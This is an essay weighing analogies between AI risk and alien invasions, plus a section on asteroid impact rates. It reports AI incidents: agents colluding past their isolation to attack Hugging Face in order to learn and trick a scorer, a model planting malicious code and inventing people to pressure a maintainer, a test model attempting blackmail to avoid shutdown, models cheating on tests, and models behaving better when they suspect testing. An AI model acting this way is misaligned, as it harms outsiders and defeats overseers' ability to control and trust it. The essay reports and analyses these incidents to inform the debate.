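Astronomers take the possibility of intelligent aliens seriously, but a huge number of planets is weak evidence of how likely they are. The expected number of civilisations like ours is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the chance that each one produces such a civilisation. The economist Wim Naudé, in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites an estimate of about 7 × 10²⁰ rocky planets around small, dim stars alone. If the chance per planet is one in 10¹⁸, those planets hold about 700 civilisations. If it is one in 10²⁴, the chance that they hold even one is below one in a thousand. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because we know of only one inhabited planet.

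The aliens would also have to get here. Naudé reports an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that humanity should meet an expanding alien civilisation in around 500 million years. If we treat this as a constant rate, which is crude, the chance of a meeting in the next hundred years is about one in 5 million. Even if the aliens were certain to kill all 8 billion of us, that would mean 1,600 expected deaths. A 1% chance of extinction from AI over the same period would mean 80 million, which is 50,000 times as many.

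Governments have good reason to ignore aliens because an invasion in any period they plan for is extremely improbable. The same reason applies to AI only if an AI catastrophe is also extremely improbable. Omaar seems to think it is but doesn't give an estimate, and we can't derive one from the comparison with aliens.

Hawking's warning also fits the argument less well than it first appears. According to Naudé, Hawking advised humans not to try to contact aliens or advertise our existence. Jared Diamond, the geographer, likewise called astronomers who planned to beam out radio signals naive and even dangerous. Both wanted people to refrain from doing something that might bring the danger about, rather than to build planetary defences. The closest equivalent for AI would be to refrain from building a superintelligence. Omaar could fairly answer that holding back AI needs much better evidence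 behind it, because it could mean giving up a great deal, while keeping quiet requires almost no sacrifice.

### What the alien version leaves out

Omaar's own summary of the signatories' view suggests that they don't argue only from "possible and deadly". It also mentions the rapid progress of the field and the race between a few companies to build "God-like AI", neither of which has a counterpart in the version about aliens.

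The most obvious omission is that people are building AI. Several of the companies whose heads signed the statement are trying to make systems that surpass humans, and they spend enormous sums on it. No one is known to be constructing an alien invasion. (The comparison would be closer if astronomers had already spotted a fleet, and other writers use that very case as a warning.)

People can also measure how fast AI is improving. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, finds that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened. Astronomers' continuing discovery of planets, by contrast, doesn't bring an alien invasion any closer. However, UK AISI's measurements come from a narrow set of tasks, and nobody knows how far along that scale a superintelligence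 would be.

Finally, people can influence the risk from AI. Developers decide how to train a model and whether to release it, and governments can restrict both. People may be unable to do anything useful against a civilisation that can cross interstellar space. This difference makes work on AI risk more worthwhile, but it does not make a catastrophe more probable. If anything, it makes one less probable, because people who see a danger coming may act on it.

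Omaar's argument does work against a cruder case for worrying about AI. Naudé quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that work on the problem was urgent "even if there is only a small chance" of superintelligence. With no lower limit on "small", the same reasoning would justify work on alien invasions. Richard Chappell's version requires at least a 1% chance within a decade, so we can ignore alien invasions, but anyone who uses his version has to show that AI meets that threshold.

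A more important part of Omaar's point also holds. Discovering planets with liquid water would raise the chance that aliens exist, but it would not be evidence about whether they are hostile. Similarly, evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable is not by itself evidence that they would harm people, let alone that they could kill everyone. UK AISI's results support this. In July 2026 it reported that every model in an analysis of its hacking tests had tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not cheat more often. It concluded that how developers train a model matters a good deal, not just how capable the model is. Three months earlier, it had found that two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, though it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test.

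### The charge that there was no evidence

Omaar also says that the people who warn of extinction "provide no evidence—or even explanation" of how it would happen. This is true of the one-sentence statement, but the signatories had already given explanations elsewhere, and Omaar's own article mentions two: a hostile AI might destroy civilisation on purpose, or an indifferent one might outcompete people for land and energy.

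A fuller explanation had been in print for years: a capable system with the wrong goal would resist correction. Swoboda and colleagues trace this argument through books and papers back to 1965. It starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what we want from a machine. King Midas had the same difficulty when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and could no longer eat. One can reject any step of the argument, and many people do.

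The complaint about evidence was much fairer. In 2023 the case rested mostly on reasoning about systems that did not exist. Researchers knew that AI systems sometimes found loopholes in the tasks they were given. They now have some examples of a system acting against real people in pursuit of a goal, but they had hardly any then.

The largest is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given many agents hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the reasoning they wrote down, their main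 aim was to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They went ahead despite recognising that the attack lay outside their tasks, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. The attack was also unnecessary because, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place the check that the agents were trying to get round.

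Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that when the company deleted the agents' message board, the agents built another and carried on. These reports cast doubt on the expectation that people will notice an AI system misbehaving and stop it.

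Other findings are more reassuring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. In a shorter summary of the METR investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. The investigation was limited, however, because nearly all the records came from a single week, and there were so many that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

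UK AISI had a smaller incident that month, but it was in one way more troubling because it involved deceiving a stranger. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of the 10 were runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no sign that anyone came to harm.

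One innocent explanation is that the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for UK AISI by replaying the episode in a simulation. They kept adding information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As they did, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample when they let it carry on with the task, even after 16 such additions. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would do harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, held back, perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test. Questioning a model is therefore a poor way to find out what it will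 do, since it can give the right answer about harm and still not act on it.

Experts disagree about how significant these incidents are. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incidents. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the usual filters off, had set up some of the tasks wrongly, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more alarmed. He says AI companies "still can't" prevent this behaviour, even though they stand to gain billions by doing so.

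The replays give each of them some support. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit order not to attack, Mythos 5 obeyed in 22 of 25 samples, so much of the trouble did come from what people had failed to say. But "it did what it was asked" does not explain the three samples in which it disobeyed, or why some agents in the original test broke out of the exercise even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

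We also don't know how common such behaviour is. The figure of one run in five comes from one model on one difficult test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of its models at work, which found four cases of unauthorised access to outsiders' systems and nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million understates the rate among models that could have done this, because a model with no connection to the outside world can't break into outsiders' systems, and a first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million of the records for closer reading.

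Omaar's charge is therefore out of date for AI systems that pursue a task past the limits people set, but it still holds for extinction. None of the agents is known to have wanted to hurt anyone for its own sake or to keep power after its task was over, and one careful volunteer defeated the most elaborate deception. People still disagree about what would have to be true for such behaviour to kill everyone. Even so, AI researchers now have misbehaviour they can replay and try to correct, while no one has yet observed alien life of any kind.

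### Aliens as a reason to build AI faster

Omaar also has a practical worry, that fear of AI will distract politicians from using it to improve health care, education and transport. Investment, at least, did not suffer. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, which they attribute to the success of ChatGPT. It is harder to tell whether the warnings delayed useful legislation.

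Naudé also opposes slowing AI down, but he reaches that conclusion by taking aliens seriously. He complains that economists and students of existential risk have neglected them, which supports Omaar's claim that hardly anyone prepares for an invasion. He argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AI systems, because a civilisation on our path is likely to develop superintelligence, and some have had a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

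Naudé gives two reasons to expect such an AI to be dangerous. One is that the galaxy's resources are finite, so civilisations that expand will tend to crowd out those that don't. The other is the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. According to this hypothesis, no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly become strong, so the safest course is to hide and to destroy anyone you find. He sets this out as a game. If Earth broadcasts a signal, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. Replying and staying silent are worth 0 to them, while a strike is worth a positive amount, d, because it removes a future rival. They therefore strike, so Earth does best not to broadcast.

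The result depends entirely on those payoffs. Suppose friendly contact is worth g to the aliens and a strike sets them back by c, perhaps because it reveals their position to someone stronger. (Naudé mentions this danger but leaves it out of the calculation.) They will then strike only if d − c is greater than g, and nobody knows d, c or g. Naudé calls the paper a thought experiment and concedes that it may project human motives onto machines.

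He advises developing AI faster, since without it humanity may one day be defenceless against an alien AI. He also suggests, as a reason for caution, that we may see no aliens because technological civilisations destroy themselves, possibly by building superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because an AI that had destroyed its makers would still be around to colonise the galaxy, and we ought to see signs of that.

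The case for speed is weak because a meeting with aliens is so unlikely. At a rate of one meeting every 500 million years, delaying advanced AI by a century would add a risk of about one in 5 million. If the delay cut the risk from our own AI by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent 5,000 times as much risk as it added.

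## Approaching aliens as a reason to worry

Omaar's comparison works because an alien invasion is so improbable that no sensible government plans for one. Other writers reach the opposite conclusion by supposing that aliens are already on their way. This removes the need to estimate how many planets have life or how often civilisations meet, and leaves the problem of how to respond to the arrival of something more intelligent than we are, when we know little about what it wants.

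### The email from a superior civilisation

In 2014, with the science-fiction film *Transcendence* in cinemas, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned against treating highly intelligent machines as mere fiction. In a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they imagined a superior alien civilisation sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades", and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. They thought people were treating AI in much the same way, because little serious research on its dangers took place outside four non-profit institutes. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were not neutral about who should do more research, since all three advised one of those institutes, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the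 University of Cambridge (2014).

Russell sharpened the story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Will Henshall retells it in a *Time* profile, the aliens send an email warning that they are 30 to 50 years away, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply.

The joke is about preparation, so it works whether or not the aliens are hostile. Russell was arguing with people who thought superintelligence was too distant to worry about. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had likened the worry to fretting about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start work depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If superintelligence is 30 years away and making it safe takes 40, starting now is already ten years too late. Russell also objected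 to the Mars comparison because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people there, whereas huge resources were already going into AI. A closer comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe.

The email story won't persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist, because in it the aliens confirm that they are coming. Many people had that doubt at the time. Russell quotes a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He replies that the report gave no evidence for this, and that betting against human ingenuity is a poor way to guard against the risk. AI has improved so much since 2019 that the bet now looks worse. Several companies also say openly that they intend to build a superintelligence, much as the aliens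 announce their arrival in the email.

Russell thinks people have begun to answer. In March 2023 he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and governments became more willing to listen. "Humanity returned to the office", he told Henshall. He also said it had become much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

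### A starship nobody can explain

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen by imagining aliens who tell us nothing, unlike Russell's, who give notice that they are coming.

Cowen had posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on his blog that March, and the online magazine The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He expects AI to overturn much of society, and thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad, but he objects to forecasting. Nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of the fossil fuel era had much idea where it would lead, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He therefore answers predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", accepting extinction as a distant possibility but holding that "all specific scenarios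 are pretty unlikely".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. To show the flaw, Alexander imagines that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The situation could hardly be more uncertain, yet nobody would infer that the ship is safe. Not knowing what the aliens want is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is sure they will kill us and anyone who is sure they won't.

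Alexander admits that he has trouble finding the strong version of Cowen's case, so he tries several possible versions. In one, Cowen is relying on the historical record, in which hardly anything has come close to killing everyone. Alexander replies that there is no record of alien starships, and that with AI, people can choose a record that supports either conclusion.

Or perhaps Cowen reasons that the future could go in a hundred different ways and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander applies the same reasoning to the alien starship. The aliens may want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion, or buy some uranium and leave. They may be on their way to colonise Venus, or they may have died long ago and left the ship drifting. With 99 such stories alongside "the aliens kill all humans", the chance of extinction by this reasoning is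 1%, and inventing more stories could bring it below 0.5%.

But the number of stories depends on how finely the storyteller divides them. Splitting each of the 99 harmless stories in two gives a list of 199 entries, and the chance of death falls to about 0.5%. Splitting "the aliens kill all humans" into 100 versions (for our metals, out of fear, through a germ they didn't know they carried) also gives 199 entries, but 100 of them are fatal, so the chance of death is just over 50%. Neither change adds any information about the ship. Equal shares make sense only if the stories are equally probable, and a made-up list gives no reason to think they are. In one of Alexander's examples, the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. That story should not get the same share as "the aliens want to study us".

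The list also mixes up motives and outcomes. Aliens who came to study us might kill us in the process, and aliens who cared only about Venus might do it by accident. A better method is to estimate the chance that the aliens can kill everyone, the chance that something they want would then lead them to do it, and the chance that we would fail to stop them. Someone who puts these at 90%, 10% and 90% gets a risk of about 8%. The numbers are guesses, but the method shows which guess to argue about, and inventing more stories doesn't change the result.

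Cowen is right that each specific scenario is unlikely, but that doesn't help his argument much. Fifty mutually exclusive routes to extinction, each with a 0.2% chance, add up to a 10% chance of extinction. The probabilities of happy futures add up in the same way, so we can't tell which group is more likely overall from how unlikely each detailed story is.

Alexander's last suggestion is that Cowen treats anything unproven as having no chance of happening. He compares this with the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan, when doctors reassured people that there was "no evidence" the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had studied this yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

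Alexander also says that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the deliberately meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?" This is the weakest part of the post, because the rule has the same fault as counting scenarios. "The aliens will kill us", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will ignore us" can't each have a 50% chance, since only one can be true and the total would be 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any number, whether 1% or 50%. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI. He says his own estimate of 33% comes from thinking about the question a lot, and his fairest complaint is that Cowen offers no estimate.

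### What Cowen's argument still has going for it

"Therefore, it'll be fine" is Alexander's paraphrase, not a quotation from Cowen. Cowen supports work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He also makes two arguments that Alexander leaves out of his three readings.

It is easier to destroy than to create, so it is easier to describe destruction than how a complicated society holds together. Someone who spends years arguing about the future will therefore grow more pessimistic whether or not pessimism is justified. This bias is a good reason to distrust the number of doom stories, just as Alexander distrusts the number of harmless stories about the starship, but it doesn't settle how much to discount them. The bias would exist even if the danger were real, so it doesn't show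 that the danger is small.

Cowen also imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if it were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is impossible. Most living Americans have taken for granted their country's dominance and the absence of radical technological change, but he argues that both are ending anyway. The choice is therefore between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. If America held back, he thinks, it would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation.

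The starship analogy doesn't rebut Cowen's argument, and in one way it supports it. The ship is coming whatever we do, so the only sensible debate is about how to meet it. Cowen thinks the same of AI. If he is wrong, and governments could agree to slow down, the case for going ahead loses its main support. Even if he is right, uncertainty about how AI's arrival will turn out is a reason to spend much more on preparing for it.

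In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), Cowen also argued that the worriers need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. It is reasonable to ask for a convincing case from anyone who wants a burdensome law. But Cowen also claims that nobody can foresee these futures, so it is hard to see what case would satisfy him.

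*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* challenges the claim itself, arguing that the people who correctly predicted AI's recent progress are the same people who worry about controlling it. Their record is some evidence in their favor, although predicting what a system will be able to do is different from predicting whether it will do harm. Cowen also accepts that people can imperfectly predict a technology's short-term effects. An engineer can warn that a particular reactor may melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change the world over a century. Whether warnings about AI are more like the engineer's or more like predictions of the printing press's long-term effects depends on how soon the systems arrive and how well anyone understands them.

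### Hinton's invasion fleet

Geoffrey Hinton has compared AI with aliens since he left Google in May 2023. He said then that it was as if aliens had landed and nobody had quite realised "because they speak very good English", according to The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023). In a 2025 interview with the podcast Keen On America, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, he argued that people should be as concerned as if they had seen an alien invasion fleet through a telescope.

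Alexander's starship might have been carrying missionaries, but Hinton's version has an invasion fleet, so taken literally it assumes the hostility that critics deny. It also suggests that an attack is nearly certain, whereas Hinton usually puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and the headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, gives only 1%.

Hinton has a separate argument for why AI might turn against people, which he gave at an event in July 2025 (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). He made the familiar point that power and continued operation help with almost any goal, which makes them natural subgoals, as getting to an airport is for someone travelling from Switzerland to North America. He pointed to a language model that had tried (in a staged test) to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. By September 2026 he was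 saying that an AI might derive subgoals that made it want to get rid of people, even with no malicious person behind it (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026).

On this account, comparing AI to an alien fleet gives the wrong idea of the AI's motive. Invaders want Earth, whereas the AI that Hinton describes is trying to finish a task people gave it, and people have become an obstacle. The danger could be just as great, but the remedy is different, because nobody can retrain an invader. Hinton proposes building "AI mothers", systems with strong maternal instincts towards humans. He argues that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more powerful being that cares for a weaker one. The idea is speculative, and it would not apply to a real alien fleet.

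Hinton calls AI "alien", and not just very clever, because developers can make many copies of the same neural network, train each on different material and let them pool what they have learned. People cannot merge their memories like that. He also thinks the public underestimates AI. In the abstract for *Living with Alien Beings*, a talk at MIT, he said he would speculate on why people are not more scared, and called it "crazy" to think that language models are just stochastic parrots, programs that string words together without understanding them.

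The aliens' predicted arrival has also been getting closer. Russell's 2019 email put it between 2049 and 2069. The notes to Hinton's 2025 interview give 5 to 20 years for superintelligence. In October 2026, Hinton said that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said the month before that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of the risk was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The bus does not quite match the comparison to an invasion fleet, because a passenger can refuse to board a bus but nobody can refuse an invasion. AI is more like the bus for humanity as a whole, since people could in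 principle agree not to build a superintelligence. It is more like the fleet for any one country that cannot stop the others, and Cowen's argument about the plane is strongest in that case.

Hinton's practical requests are more modest than planetary defence. On the day the interview appeared, he and Yoshua Bengio joined hundreds of scientists in calling for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models able to hack, and would record containment failures. A month later he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people could still do many things to prevent the worst but were not making nearly enough effort.

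### Thirty aliens with an IQ of 300

Sceptics can object that an alien fleet has weapons, numbers and a motive, while AI has none of these. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tried to make the analogy work without them in *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* (2025). In Dynomight's story, a ship is bringing 30 aliens to Earth, and no more ships are coming. The aliens have no better technology than we do and breed about as fast as humans, so their one advantage is that each has an IQ of 300. Readers then criticised the essay in detail on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

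Few people would say that the approach of the aliens was definitely fine. Dynomight then adds that an AI with an IQ of 300 might really arrive in the next few decades. Anyone who accepts both points has to accept some risk from AI.

The post was a response to longer arguments that a machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, that almost any goal leads it to seek power, and that the power it gains puts it beyond human control. A doubter can reject any of these steps. Dynomight told readers on another discussion site that the aim was to find the scenario that needs the fewest assumptions, even if it isn't the most likely one, so the aliens don't multiply quickly. Dynomight agreed that rapid copying would make the story more alarming but worried that it would increase the "surface area of disagreement", since some people think limits on computing power would stop an AI from reproducing.

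The omission makes the story much less frightening. One reader thought the aliens would probably be fine for the first two hundred years, with the risk growing as their population approached 100,000. At 4% annual growth, which would be very fast for humans, 30 aliens would take about 200 years to reach that number. A company with enough chips could run 100,000 copies of an AI model as soon as training finished.

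Several readers on Hacker News were not scared of 30 aliens. One argued that intelligence achieves nothing without status or influence, and that most start-ups consist of clever people who fail to sell a $20 subscription. Another replied that the aliens would gain influence by going into business, and that within ten years they might be running Dell and beating everyone else on the price of laptops. The start-up example is weak evidence, because the founders mostly lose to other clever people, and the aliens would have no human equals. Yet running Dell is a long way from ending civilisation, and it seems quite possible that the aliens would become very rich and humanity would survive.

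A reader pointed out that IQ ranks people against other people, so a score of 300 has no clear meaning. Dynomight's argument still works if the number just means "much cleverer than anyone alive".

Dynomight also conjectured that people who aren't worried almost never truly accept that an AI with an IQ of 300 and every human ability may appear, while those who do truly accept it are almost always at least somewhat worried. This is probably partly right. Some of the Hacker News replies said only that current AI is a fancy guessing machine, which doesn't address what AI might become in the coming decades. But the word "truly" makes the conjecture hard to test, because one can always say that a calm person hasn't truly accepted the premise. The critics in Noema granted superintelligence for the sake of argument and still saw no realistic path to extinction.

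Dynomight considers the argument fine as an intellectual exercise, but says that anyone who wants to use it for a particular policy must also compare risks with rewards. Two people can accept everything in the story of the 30 aliens and still want very different laws, because they estimate the risk differently. Someone who gives such an AI a 10% chance of arriving, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, puts the risk at one in 1,000, while someone who says 80% and 25% puts it at one in five. Dynomight thinks the risk is large enough to justify spending a lot, but is unsure what to spend it on, and says that none of this follows from the minimal argument.

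That concession protects the argument from Omaar's objection, because Dynomight never claimed that a risk above zero justified a crash programme. One Hacker News reader, like Omaar, concluded that people should take neither AI nor aliens seriously.

### How AI differs from approaching aliens

*Let's Talk About AI X-Risk*, a sceptical essay, criticises "metaphors stretched past the point of usefulness". The alien analogy is an obvious candidate. Decades of films have linked aliens with mass slaughter, so the analogy may leave a listener more afraid than the argument justifies. AI also differs from visitors from space in at least five ways, some of which make it more worrying and others less.

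The most basic difference between AI and approaching aliens is that people make AI. They can decide what to train it for, or decide not to build it, and no one has that choice about a starship. Yann LeCun has long argued that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people put one in. Russell replies that it will appear anyway, as a subgoal. People can also make something without understanding it. Nate Soares, who has worked on AI alignment for over a decade, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like modern methods and the present "lack of understanding", would be a death sentence. Most experts are less certain. The fact that people make AI lowers the risk to the extent that developers know how to shape what they build and are willing to stop when they don't. It also adds dangers that aliens wouldn't bring, such as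 commercial rivalry and customers who want a weapon.

Developers also train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas aliens might not share a single concept with us. A system that has read so much is unlikely to misunderstand a request in the way that ruined King Midas, but it may understand people without caring about them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell agrees that it might understand them, but says it would still not count them as problems unless its objective did. UK AISI's replays of Mythos 5 are a small example, since the model could say that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out. Human writing also teaches bad habits. Hinton thinks the model that attempted blackmail had picked up the idea from the internet. A dangerous AI that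 is fluent in English is more likely to use fraud and persuasion than the weapons we imagine aliens having, and the harm may be harder to notice.

Unlike aliens arriving in a self-sufficient starship, AI depends on human infrastructure. One reader of Dynomight's post reckoned that a world war or societal collapse would finish off AI within months, because it needs chip factories, power stations and data links. Another replied that most of humanity would be dead by then too, since people rely on the same networks. Like the checkpoints in the Noema essay, this dependence lowers the risk of a sudden massacre but gives much less protection against an AI that waits.

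The same applies to the off switch. Russell says that a superintelligence will already have thought of it, and that we can no more "just switch it off" than we can beat a champion Go program just by putting stones on the right squares. This assumes a very capable opponent, but switching off an AI may also be difficult for more ordinary reasons. A Hacker News commenter recalled that OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o and then brought it back because users protested. Another replied that fans once got a games company to revive an old version of World of Warcraft, and that this doesn't show the game was plotting. That is true, but users can make a system hard to switch off even if it isn't plotting, and they will resist more strongly if the system runs their hospital than if it is a chatbot.

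*That Alien Message*, a short story retold in an animation, puts humans in the AI's position. They discover that they live in a simulation run by aliens, work out the aliens' physics from the messages they receive, and escape. The humans depend on the aliens' hardware as completely as any AI depends on ours, but this doesn't save the aliens. One commenter called the story a poor analogy for AI risk but a reasonable way to get a feel for what a very superhuman mind might do. That seems about right, since the outcome of a story is the author's choice.

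Being able to inspect and edit AI probably lowers the risk more than any other difference between AI and approaching aliens. Astronomers could learn very little about the crew of a distant ship, whereas AI developers have every number that makes up their model. They can run it a thousand times in the same situation, change one detail, look at what happens inside, and retrain it. A reader of Dynomight's post argued that preparing for intelligent aliens is hopeless unless we have a blueprint of their biology, or a related species with an IQ of 50 to study, and that we have no equivalent for true AI. But today's models may well be the equivalent of that related species. How useful they are depends on whether their successors work in a similar way. Having all the numbers doesn't mean developers understand them, and some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Editing can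 also increase the risk, since anyone who obtains a model's weights can try to train away its safeguards.

Finally, AI arrives gradually, whereas aliens land on a particular day. Each AI system is somewhat more capable than the one before, so people get to see what goes wrong while the systems are still weak. Hinton also compares us to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who had better worry about what happens when it grows up, and this fits gradual progress better than his alien fleet does. The owner has time to learn, but can also get used to having a tiger in the house. Hinton notes that people once dismissed as science fiction the idea that AI agents would go rogue and learn to talk to one another, "and it's all happened".

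Gradual arrival lowers the risk if developers fix the faults they find and the fixes still work on stronger systems. Otherwise, it mainly changes how people lose control. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes and criticises an argument in which AI systems gradually gain most power and resources without an invasion, because they are better than people at acquiring them. The pace may not stay gradual, since Hinton told Kennedy that AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help.

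## Asteroids and pandemics: threats with a known frequency

Astronomers can work out how often an asteroid of a given size hits the Earth, and historians can count past epidemics, but there is no record of alien arrivals to count. People who worry about AI have compared its risks to both asteroids and pandemics. The physicist Max Tegmark chose an asteroid, and the signatories of the 2023 statement named pandemics.

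### How often asteroids hit the Earth

Craters on the Moon can last for billions of years because it has no weather to wear them away. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) explains how researchers use them to estimate an impact rate. They count the craters of each size on a surface whose age they have estimated, and calculate how big a rock would make each one. If a surface is a billion years old and has ten craters of a certain size, rocks of the matching size have hit it about once every 100 million years. The age and the conversion from crater to rock are both uncertain, so researchers check the rate against the asteroids that telescopes can see.

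Astronomers can measure how often small rocks hit the Moon by watching for new craters. Crater counts imply that one new 50-metre crater should appear there each year, made by a rock about 1.5 metres across. According to *Probing the Moon from Future Asteroid Impacts* (2025), a NASA orbiter detected new craters forming at about that rate between 2009 and 2015.

Sky surveys provide a separate estimate. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of 5 million asteroids at least 140 metres wide, big enough to devastate a region. Three hit the Earth over 150 simulated years, a chance of four in a billion per asteroid per year. Astronomers had found about 10,500 real asteroids of this size, probably 46% of the total, which implies that there are about 22,800. At that rate, one would hit the Earth about every 11,000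 years. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three hits, and one more or one fewer would have changed it to about 8,000 or 17,000 years.

*NEOMOD 3* (2024), a more elaborate model of the asteroid population, gives an interval of 19,000 to 24,000 years for the same size. The first three rows below also come from *NEOMOD 3*, and the last comes from *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* (2021). The chances per century follow from the intervals.

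| Width of asteroid | Average time between impacts | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 m | About 40 years | Over 90% |
| Over 140 m | 19,000–24,000 years | About 1 in 200 |
| Over 1 km | 570,000–660,000 years | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Over 5 km | 30–60 million years | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 600,000 |

The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km wide, so only the last row has much to do with extinction. Counts of fireballs suggest that 10-metre asteroids arrive every 10 years, four times as often as the model implies. But a fourfold disagreement is small next to the disagreements about AI, and the estimates have been stable for a long time. Nugent and colleagues list a 1958 estimate for asteroids over 130 metres that is within 15% of two recent estimates for asteroids over 140 metres. They infer that undiscovered asteroids are "known unknowns", on much the same orbits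 as known ones. Objects from other solar systems might be an exception.

Searching for asteroids also lowers the risk estimate. No asteroid discovered so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so the remaining danger comes from undiscovered ones. Nugent and colleagues estimate that counting only these could lower the long-run figure for asteroids over 140 metres by 38% to 55%.

### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

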